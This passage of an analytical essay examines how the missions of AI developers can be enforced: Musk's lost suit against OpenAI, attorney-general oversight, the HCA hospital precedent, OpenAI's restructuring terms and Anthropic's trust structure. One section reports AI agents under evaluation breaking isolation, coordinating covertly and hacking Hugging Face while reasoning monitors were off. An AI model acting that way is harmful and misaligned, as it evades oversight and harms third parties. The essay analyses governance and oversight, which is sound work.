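The remaining question was what Musk had given the money for. A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift for a specific purpose does. Musk maintained that he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it share its technology openly. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in closing arguments that the money came without conditions (Michigan Public, 2026). In January 2026 the judge had found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial. She also held that a donor's condition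 can be binding even if it only repeats the charity's stated purpose. That holding is the most useful part of the case for anyone hoping to enforce a charity's mission, although one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

Musk was an awkward representative of the public. He owned a competitor, xAI, and until shortly before the trial he had asked for a single remedy, which OpenAI (2026) described in a court filing as a payment of more than $100 billion from the nonprofit to Musk himself. In April 2026 he asked for any money to go to the nonprofit instead, and for the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business. He dropped his fraud claims days before the trial opened, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026).

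After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours on 18 May to decide that Musk had sued too late. They found that he knew of OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

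Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that he had known about the for-profit subsidiary since 2019. The Daily Journal reports both arguments. The dispute shows that a three-year deadline works badly when a mission changes gradually. In 2019 the nonprofit was still in charge and returns were capped, so a suit might have looked premature, but by the time the change was obvious, the deadline had passed.

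California law gives the attorney general longer, ten years, to bring a claim for breach of a charitable trust, so a claim over the 2019 transfer of staff and technology would still have been in time when Musk lost. But by then the attorney general had already dealt with OpenAI's structure through the restructuring agreements.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as the date on which someone learned something. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Swift (2026) reported that Musk's antitrust claims could still go to a second trial, but they concern competition, not the mission.

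### Small offices and elected officers

Attorneys general do not have the staff to watch every charity. A 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School, *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, counted about 355 full-time-equivalent employees overseeing charities in the states that replied. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one. The United States had roughly 1.5 million registered nonprofits at the time, or more than 4,000 for each employee. These figures are ten years old, and California's office is one of the larger ones. But even a large office would struggle to find people who could judge whether an AI developer had tested a model properly.

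The offices that enforce charity law are most effective when someone has taken money. In 2024 New York's attorney general persuaded a jury that Wayne LaPierre, the longtime head of the National Rifle Association, had misspent the organization's funds, and the jury ordered him to repay $4.35 million. Bills for private flights were good evidence of misspending, but no comparable record shows that a nonprofit has stopped benefiting humanity.

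Perhaps for this reason, state officials have mostly pursued OpenAI as a seller of consumer products. When 42 attorneys general began investigating the company in June 2026, New York's subpoena covered advertising, user data and the treatment of minors (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). California's suit in November also relied on laws other than charity law. No attorney general has yet asked a court to decide whether OpenAI is keeping to its mission.

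Voters elect the attorney general in more than forty states, including California and Delaware, and those voters are not the same people as a charity's beneficiaries. In 2002 the trust that funds a Pennsylvania school for poor children considered selling its controlling stake in Hershey, the chocolate maker, to diversify its investments. People in the town feared losing jobs. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to block the sale, and the trust abandoned it. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million. An attorney general whose action might drive OpenAI out of California would face the same kind of pressure from voters, who are a tiny fraction of humanity.

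Attorneys general settle a large share of their cases. A settlement is cheaper than a trial and can include terms no court would order, such as regular meetings with the attorney general's staff. But the public has no lawyer of its own in the negotiation. A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot object to a settlement before a judge, as members of a class action can, even if the attorney general accepted too little. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring this way, and no judge had to approve them.

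## Conditions attached to a restructuring, with someone to watch them

An attorney general has the most bargaining power when a charity wants to sell its business or change its structure. An objection can delay the deal in court for years, so the charity and its investors will accept many conditions to avoid one. These conditions can be far more specific than the charity's purpose. For example, a judge can decide much more easily whether a hospital has closed its maternity ward than whether it "serves the community". But most of the bargaining power disappears when the deal closes, and after that the public depends on the conditions the attorney general got in writing.

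### Ten years of promises in Asheville

Until 2019 Mission Health was a nonprofit that ran the main hospital in Asheville, in western North Carolina, and five smaller hospitals in the region. That year it sold them to HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital company in the United States, for about $1.5 billion. The money went to a new charity, the Dogwood Health Trust, which makes grants in the area. Patients had the most at stake, because many had no other hospital within easy reach, but they had no vote on the sale.

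Josh Stein, then the state's attorney general, agreed not to object after HCA accepted changes to the purchase agreement. HCA promised to continue a list of services for ten years, including emergency, trauma and cancer care in Asheville. An earlier draft had given the rural hospitals firm protection for only five years. HCA also promised to build a 120-bed psychiatric hospital in Asheville and a replacement hospital in the small town of Franklin. An independent monitor would check HCA's compliance every year and report to Dogwood, which could enforce the promises.

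HCA built both hospitals, which anyone could confirm without a monitor. The trouble was with the services. Residents and doctors complained for years about thin staffing and long waits, but the monitor, a consulting firm called Gibbins Advisors, treated the quality of care as outside its remit. Its job was to check HCA against the list, so if the list required an emergency department and Asheville had one, HCA was in compliance, however long people waited there. The firm reported no breach in the years before the state sued.

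Stein sued HCA in December 2023, almost five years into the ten-year term. He alleged that it had let emergency, trauma and cancer care decline so far that it was no longer providing the services it had promised. According to his complaint, so many cancer specialists had left that some patients with blood cancers had to travel elsewhere for treatment. He asked the court to make HCA restore the services. HCA denied any breach and argued that the agreement specified which services it had to offer but set no standard for their quality.

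Both positions are reasonable readings of a promise not to discontinue a service. A cancer ward with no cancer doctors has clearly been discontinued and one that is a single doctor short clearly hasn't, but the agreement set no numerical threshold between the two. A maximum waiting time or a minimum number of oncologists would have let the monitor report a breach in the first bad year. But HCA would have resisted such terms, and a staffing level set in 2019 might have been impossible to meet during the pandemic a year later.

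The North Carolina Business Court cleared the case for trial in July 2026 (Law360, *NC Attorney General's Clash With HCA Cleared For Trial*). Jeff Jackson, Stein's successor, said that HCA "threw every argument against the wall" to get the case dismissed (Sonmez, 2026, *Judge allows NC attorney general's lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital*). In October, HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the purchase agreement at all, which state senator Julie Mayfield called "grasping at straws" (North Carolina Health News, 2026, *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority to enforce purchase*). If HCA wins that point, enforcement would fall to Dogwood, which did not bring the lawsuit.

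HCA also benefits from delay because its ten-year promises expire in early 2029. If a trial and an appeal take until the middle of 2028, an order to restore cancer care would protect patients for little more than six months.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's restructuring agreements came out of the same kind of bargain. In December 2024 the company proposed to separate its nonprofit from the business, leaving the nonprofit as a grantmaker with a minority of the shares. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October and, according to the Delaware Department of Justice, hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In a letter that month to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) still maintained that it was and would remain fully compliant with its legal obligations.

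The deal that October consisted of twenty undertakings, which California set out in a memorandum and Delaware in a separate statement with much the same terms. Bonta said the concessions meant that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

The nonprofit's control rests on a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the business's directors. It can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found in the certificate of incorporation that stockholders can do so too by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of nine, that is three directors a year. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, so if each share carries one vote, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would be needed to remove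 a director it supported. The nonprofit could then appoint a replacement with the same views. The larger weakness is that the nonprofit's board can give up the Class N shares, and the nonprofit would then lose most of its control.

The mission-only rule for safety and security decisions is narrower than the one it replaced. Before the restructuring, the for-profit's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in everything. The May 2025 letter Not For Private Gain (2025) asked the attorneys general to carry that priority over in full into the new company's certificate, but they secured it only for safety and security. A decision about lobbying against a safety law, for example, may fall under the ordinary duty to balance the mission against other interests.

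The Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power in the arrangement over what OpenAI builds. It oversees safety practices in the development and release of models, and it can halt a release or require the company to reduce a risk. A contract between the nonprofit and the business must also give it an effective right to approve the business's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the business's board but may attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

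California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a change to the mission, a change of control, any material weakening of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The nonprofit must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's powers, but no set number of days applies.

Bonta's office can bill the nonprofit for experts only when they review transactions on the 21-day list. The nonprofit would have to pay for the state's advisers if OpenAI Group agreed to a takeover, but the state would have to pay for experts to check whether the company had tested a dangerous model properly. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed does not provide for a monitor. Instead, OpenAI's executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available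 twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information for these meetings, but the memorandum gives the staff no right to inspect anything themselves.

### What a breach would trigger

The memorandum has no remedy clause. It sets no penalty for a breach, no deadline for correcting one, and no automatic consequence such as a pause in releases. Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and in paragraph 28 the attorney general reserves all his rights. A breach would therefore lead to talks, and to a lawsuit if the talks failed.

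Some terms of OpenAI's restructuring are easier to enforce in court than others. If OpenAI had missed the deadline for its second nonprofit-only director, a judge could have ordered the nonprofit to find one. A breach of the mission-only rule would be much harder to repair. The attorney general would have to prove that directors approved a risky model partly for the revenue, and by then the model would have been on sale for months or years. The judge could order the directors to decide again with the right considerations in mind, but they might reach the same decision.

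The attorney general could also, in principle, reopen the restructuring itself after a serious breach. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and omitted nothing material. The newsletter Obsolete reported that both states made their non-objection depend on OpenAI meeting the terms, and reserved the right to go to court. But OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026, and few judges would want to undo the restructuring of a company that size over, say, an inadequate annual report. Both sides know this, so the threat does little to prevent smaller breaches.

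Fines would be an awkward remedy even if the memorandum provided for them, because the nonprofit, not the business, made the agreement with the state. A court that ordered the nonprofit to pay damages would be taking money from a charity for misconduct by the company it controls.

The attorneys general keep their ordinary powers over charities. If the committee approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons, they could sue its members for breach of their duty to the mission. Jennings said soon after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Critics had wanted something firmer. The May 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain asked for either powers for the nonprofit as strong as those it already had, or an enforcement regime in the business's certificate at least as robust as the attorneys general's oversight. The deal gave the nonprofit a weaker version of its old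 powers and included no enforcement regime.

### The first year, term by term

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a verdict on each of the twenty undertakings. Its members had campaigned against the restructuring, so they had little reason to judge the undertakings generously.

| Verdict | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Nonprofit's right to appoint directors, committee's power to halt releases |
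| Presumed compliant | 8 | Committee's approval right, meetings with the attorneys general, training for directors who sit on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions, resources for the nonprofit, majority of independent directors |
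| To be determined | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director, annual public report |

The critics found no definite breach, but their most common verdict is "presumed", meaning they had seen no sign of a problem and had no way to look for one. For example, nothing about the meetings with the attorneys general is public. The officials presumably know whether the meetings happened, which is some protection, but the public has to trust both sides.

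Paul Christiano's appointment settled one of the two open verdicts, though it may not meet the exact wording of the California memorandum. The memorandum required at least one "current" nonprofit director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and Christiano was not a director when the parties signed. Read strictly, the term required an existing director to leave the business's board, which would have reduced the overlap more than adding a newcomer did. Delaware's summary of its terms requires only two directors who sit on the nonprofit's board alone. The loose wording appears to have given OpenAI an easier way to comply, and nobody has objected.

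The dispute over independent directors is also about drafting. The business's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board itself decides who counts as independent. On a narrow reading, OpenAI easily meets the requirement, because Sam Altman is the only board member from management. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten people then on the nonprofit's board as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. None of this proves that any director has put personal interests first. But an attorney general who challenged the board's judgment would have to dispute a definition that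 his own office had accepted.

The critics' third doubt is about staff. The business must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement. The clause is strong, but most of the people who would make a request also sit on the business's board, which would receive it. The nonprofit hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking, and still had no chief executive in September. There was no public evidence that anyone was employed to help the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. He was answering a question about research staff, so his answer may not reflect his view of the committee.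 Still, the agreements rely on the nonprofit to check the business's safety work.

### Kolter's committee and the Hugging Face break-in

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence against his view. Kolter said that, besides the two formal requests for a delay, the committee had held up releases many other times by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back.

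That is more than most corporate safety committees can point to. It is less clear how much it counts in favor of the agreements, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, for how long, or when. The committee existed before October 2025, so some or all of the delays may predate the undertakings. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

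The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, AI agents meant to work in isolation had been sharing messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Its systems for monitoring models' reasoning had not been running on those evaluations.

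Not For Private Gain marked the mission-only rule as potentially noncompliant largely because of these events. That judgment is probably too quick. The rule binds directors and committee members, and as far as outsiders know, employees made the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. If no director heard about the message board until later, no director weighed stockholders' interests against the mission, so there was no breach. A company could therefore comply with this rule by never telling its directors about a problem.

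The committee's best-known power, halting a release, was no use here because the models were still in testing. It also had authority over safety practices during development, and could probably have required OpenAI to turn on the missing monitors or stop the evaluation, but only if somebody told it what was happening. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee. It also had not updated its main safety framework, which dates from April 2025, to mention the committee's power to halt releases.

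OpenAI says it learned from the incident and acted. It called the break-in a "warning shot" and gave the Safety and Security Committee oversight of the investigation. In August it announced stricter safeguards for its next model, Astra, and kept many training and testing jobs on hold until they met the new standard. It also agreed to outside scrutiny that no attorney general had required. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI took these substantial steps voluntarily, however, and the restructuring agreements would not obviously stop it from ending the assessments next year.

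Christiano joined the committee in the middle of this. He helped pioneer the main method for training chatbots on human feedback, so he brings expertise that part-time directors usually lack. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, while stressing that the figures were subjective. He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Under the current terms, outsiders could verify very little of what his committee does.

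The committee's knowledge of OpenAI also depends on employees willing to bring it bad news. In October the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. Soon afterwards they wrote to the committee. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly or to work with outside experts as they had before. The letter gives only one side of the dismissals, and the three deny having been the source of a leak to the press. But if they are right that their former colleagues are afraid, the committee, which has no staff of its own, will hear less than it used to.

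Delaware's Department of Justice has since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). The article was published on 2 November, almost exactly a year after the department approved the restructuring. California had already served a subpoena, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, and it sued the company in November. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents, so Delaware may be able to find out what the committee knew in June and July. Jennings's office has not publicly alleged a breach of the agreements.

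### Asheville and OpenAI compared

The two sets of terms fail in different places.

| | Mission Health and HCA | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | An outside firm reports every year, but not on quality of care | None; regular meetings with officials, and paid experts for certain transactions only |
| Precision | Named services and buildings, with no standard of quality | Clear rules on board seats and notice; no public definition of "safety and security" |
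| Duration | Ten years, ending in early 2029 | No end date; both sides can end the agreement in writing |
| Remedy | A lawsuit for a court order, which HCA says the state cannot bring | A lawsuit in San Francisco, with no penalty set in advance |

OpenAI's lack of a monitor is the most obvious gap. An outsider with access to the company's systems might have noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were talking to one another, and could have told the committee and both attorneys general. But the record in Asheville is a reason not to expect too much from a monitor. HCA had one from the start, and patients still waited almost five years for a lawsuit because the monitor was checking for the wrong thing. A monitor at OpenAI who could only confirm that the committee existed and met would have helped just as little in July.

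In both cases the company met the precise terms, such as HCA putting up the buildings and OpenAI filling the board seat. The serious disputes are over vaguer terms, namely whether HCA's emergency care is adequate and whether OpenAI puts safety first. This doesn't show that precise terms work better, because they were also the cheapest to keep. A second director costs OpenAI almost nothing, while a delay to a major model could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

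OpenAI's agreement is better than HCA's on duration and on the state's right to enforce it. OpenAI cannot wait for the terms to expire, as HCA can. It would also struggle to argue that California has no authority, because it made its promises directly to the attorney general and accepted the jurisdiction of the San Francisco court. But a later attorney general could agree to end the memorandum, and nothing in it requires a judge's approval or public notice for that.

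A lawsuit is slow in both cases, but the delay matters more for AI. North Carolina's suit took 31 months to get clearance for trial. Better staffing would still help patients at the Asheville hospital when the judge rules. But if California sued over a release that the committee should have stopped, OpenAI would probably have replaced the model several times before a trial began.

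## Independent trustees who choose the directors

Anthropic has no charity above it for an attorney general to supervise, so its founders had to design another check. They gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) the right to choose most of the company's directors, and tried to ensure that its trustees would have no financial stake in their choices. People without shares should find it easier to give up revenue for safety. It is less clear that they could enforce such a decision if the founders, staff and investors all opposed it.

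### Trusts that serve a purpose

In 1945 Viscount Astor put nearly all the shares of *The Observer*, a British newspaper, into a trust. Its purposes included good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. An English judge held in 1952 that the trust was void. Like Ann Cracherode's gift to the Bishop of Durham, it was vague and not charitable, and nobody could enforce it.

Legislatures have since solved part of this problem by letting the person who creates a trust choose its enforcer. Section 3556 of Delaware's trust law allows a trust to have a non-charitable purpose and no beneficiaries, as long as the purpose is achievable. The trust document can name an enforcer, and if it doesn't, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. For example, a woman who leaves $200,000 for the upkeep of a vintage racing car might name a friend as enforcer. If the trustee spends the money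 on a holiday, the friend can sue, even though he will never own the car. The model act that many other states follow generally limits these trusts to 21 years, while Delaware's can last forever.

Anthropic describes the LTBT as a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its strength depends partly on who may enforce it. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company may enforce it, as may groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both are well suited to stopping trustees from ruining the business, but neither has an obvious reason to sue trustees for being too lenient with it. Anthropic could have added an enforcer who cares mainly about the trust's purpose, such as a university or a group of retired safety officials.

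### Five classes of stock

An ordinary share carries a vote on everything and a slice of the profits. In its prospectus, Anthropic divides those rights among five classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
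| T | The LTBT (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trustees fill four of the board's seven seats and the founders effectively fill the other three (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The percentages in the table can mislead, because the founders' 50.1% does not count in the election of the trustees' four directors.

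The members of the Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and five other co-founders: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of the seven can decide how its share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of them can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A deadlock would therefore leave the decision to investors. Lichtenberg also reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together that is roughly a tenth of the company, and they could give away nearly all of it and keep the 50.1%.

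Class F, the founders' share, ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class T has no end date. When Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defense against hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees would then be the only people with a special right to choose directors.

The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the committee that nominates its directors doesn't have to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. An arrangement meant to keep the board independent of management has therefore helped a manager influence who joins the board.

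### Four trustees and an empty seat

The trust has room for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. None of the four has made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees are meant to have. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the original five trustees but left in 2024.

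The fifth seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January. He left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even if they own no shares, though there is no sign that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic. A waiting period of a year or two between the roles would reduce the problem.

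Letting trustees choose their successors keeps the founders from packing the trust later, though the founders helped select the first group. Anthropic says the trust appointed Bernanke. The method's weakness is that nobody outside the trust regularly reviews its choices. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

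Outsiders can read only some of the documents that govern the trust. The prospectus is public, and Delaware supplies the certificate of incorporation on request. The blog post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) resulted from one such request. The trust agreement, which sets out the trustees' powers and how others can change them, was still private in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a review by the pseudonymous blogger loops. So was a voting agreement that the blogger suspects might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque a few days before the prospectus came out.

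This kind of trust can make its terms public. Meta, the owner of Facebook, funds its Oversight Board through another Delaware non-charitable trust. The board reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and it has published the trust's agreement on its website, including the latest amendments (Oversight Board, 2025).

### Who can overrule the trustees

The Harvard forum's 2023 account describes three ways to change the trust or its powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board, which they now have. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, which the account calls a failsafe in case the experiment went badly wrong. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the required supermajority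 would rise as the trustees' power grew.

The certificate in force just before the listing contained no such override. The blogger known as loops found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes, and inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the private trust agreement.

The listing gave the deciding role to the founders and employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, went through the whole prospectus and concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the LTBT (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The employees vote through their Class E shares, which Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes as covering specified protections. The founders' 50.1% is not enough on its own to overrule the LTBT,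 and public shareholders cannot do so without the founders, however many shares they hold.

Requiring the support of both founders and staff is strong protection against a hedge fund that wants faster product launches, because the fund would have to win over the founders, who would then have to win over the staff. It is much weaker protection against the founders themselves, since they hire and lead the people whose votes they would need.

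### A disputed release, day by day

Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a new model on Friday. They believe the model gives too much help to people who want to make biological weapons. The founders have seen the same test results and think the safeguards are good enough.

The trustees may not have had much warning. Anthropic must notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but a normal product launch is not clearly one of these. They also cannot order a delay, because under the prospectus they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI). They can advise Dario Amodei to wait, but he does not have to follow their advice.

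On Tuesday they call the directors they have appointed, including Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In October those two made up the board's safety and risk committee. The directors do not have to obey the trustees, because the directors themselves have the duty to balance the mission against other interests. Frazier had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to make the decision on a dangerous model. But Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, so a majority of directors could insist on making that decision.

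The directors meet on Wednesday. If all four trust-appointed directors vote for a delay, they win by four to three. If one of them sides with the founders, they lose by the same margin. With only three in office, the vote could tie three to three, and the certificate in force in October gave the chief executive the casting vote. The trustees filled their fourth seat in April 2026, but one of their directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. For at least four months, the trustees had the right to choose a majority of the board, but the directors they had appointed did not make up a majority.

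If the trustees lose on Wednesday, they can remove their directors and elect others. They would first have to agree, and four trustees can split two-two. Then they would need to find several qualified people willing to join the board of a company worth over a trillion dollars to overrule its founders. That would probably take weeks, and the company would release the model on Friday. The new board could still withdraw it, because customers use Anthropic's models on servers rather than downloading them, but it could not undo what users had already done with it.

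Suppose the trustees' directors win on Wednesday and Amodei refuses to comply. The board can dismiss him as chief executive but can't remove him as a director, because the founders control his seat. The founders can't use their 50.1% to unseat the trustees' directors, so their best option would be to ask the employees to help them change the trust.

The dispute would at least be hard to hide. As a listed company, Anthropic has four business days to disclose that a director has left, and if a director resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must describe the disagreement. The trustees could also speak publicly, unless their private agreement prevents it. In this example, the outcome depends heavily on which side the staff believe.

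### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power in November 2023 than Anthropic's trustees have now. It controlled the business, and no stockholder or employee could outvote it. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman lost his position as board chair and quit the same day.

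Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave (Fortune (2026)). Many had a financial interest as well as loyalty, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter. Altman returned within days, and three of those four directors left the board.

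The cause of Altman's firing is still disputed. Fortune repeats reports that safety concerns played a part, but Stokel-Walker notes that a later review by an outside law firm blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. The directors had the legal power to fire him, and no court ruled otherwise, but they lost because they could not run OpenAI without its staff.

The threat was especially effective against a board with a mission. If the directors had held firm, most of OpenAI's researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any say. The directors therefore had to consider whether humanity would be any better off, as well as what would happen to the company's value. They also weakened their position by giving almost no explanation, so employees who might have sympathized with a clear complaint had nothing to weigh against their trust in Altman.

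Anthropic's trustees would face a similar problem in some ways. Their opponents could include founders whom the staff chose to work for and two large business partners, Amazon and Google, that supply much of the company's computing power. The employees would also have a formal vote, while OpenAI's staff could only threaten to leave. But many people joined Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI, and they might side with trustees who could show them a frightening test result, whereas OpenAI's directors never tried to persuade their staff on safety grounds.

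### Older companies with trustees in charge

Trustees have controlled large businesses for well over a century, mostly in northern Europe. The founder of Carlsberg left his brewery to a Danish foundation in the 1880s, and foundations now control the drug company Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk. Such a foundation has no owners. Its board holds a controlling stake in the company for a purpose set out in the foundation's charter, and a government agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises the foundation.

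By one widely quoted Danish estimate, about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. The economists Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed no worse financially than the rest. But some of the difference in survival arises because founders tend to give away companies that are already successful, and because a foundation whose charter ties it to one company will keep that company going. The studies also measure the health of the business, so they are weak evidence that trustees would sacrifice profit for the public.

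Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann found that foundation-owned companies did better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management. This favors Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, because Anthropic's trustees do not sit on its board, while the boards of OpenAI's foundation and company overlap.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares but has 77% of the votes, so nobody can outvote it. In October 2025, with the company losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, the foundation wanted to replace directors faster than the board did. The chair and six other independent directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of the company, took over as chair of the board. But the dispute was about business performance, and no comparable case shows a Danish foundation forcing its company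 to give up a profitable product for the public's sake.

#### Hershey and Patagonia

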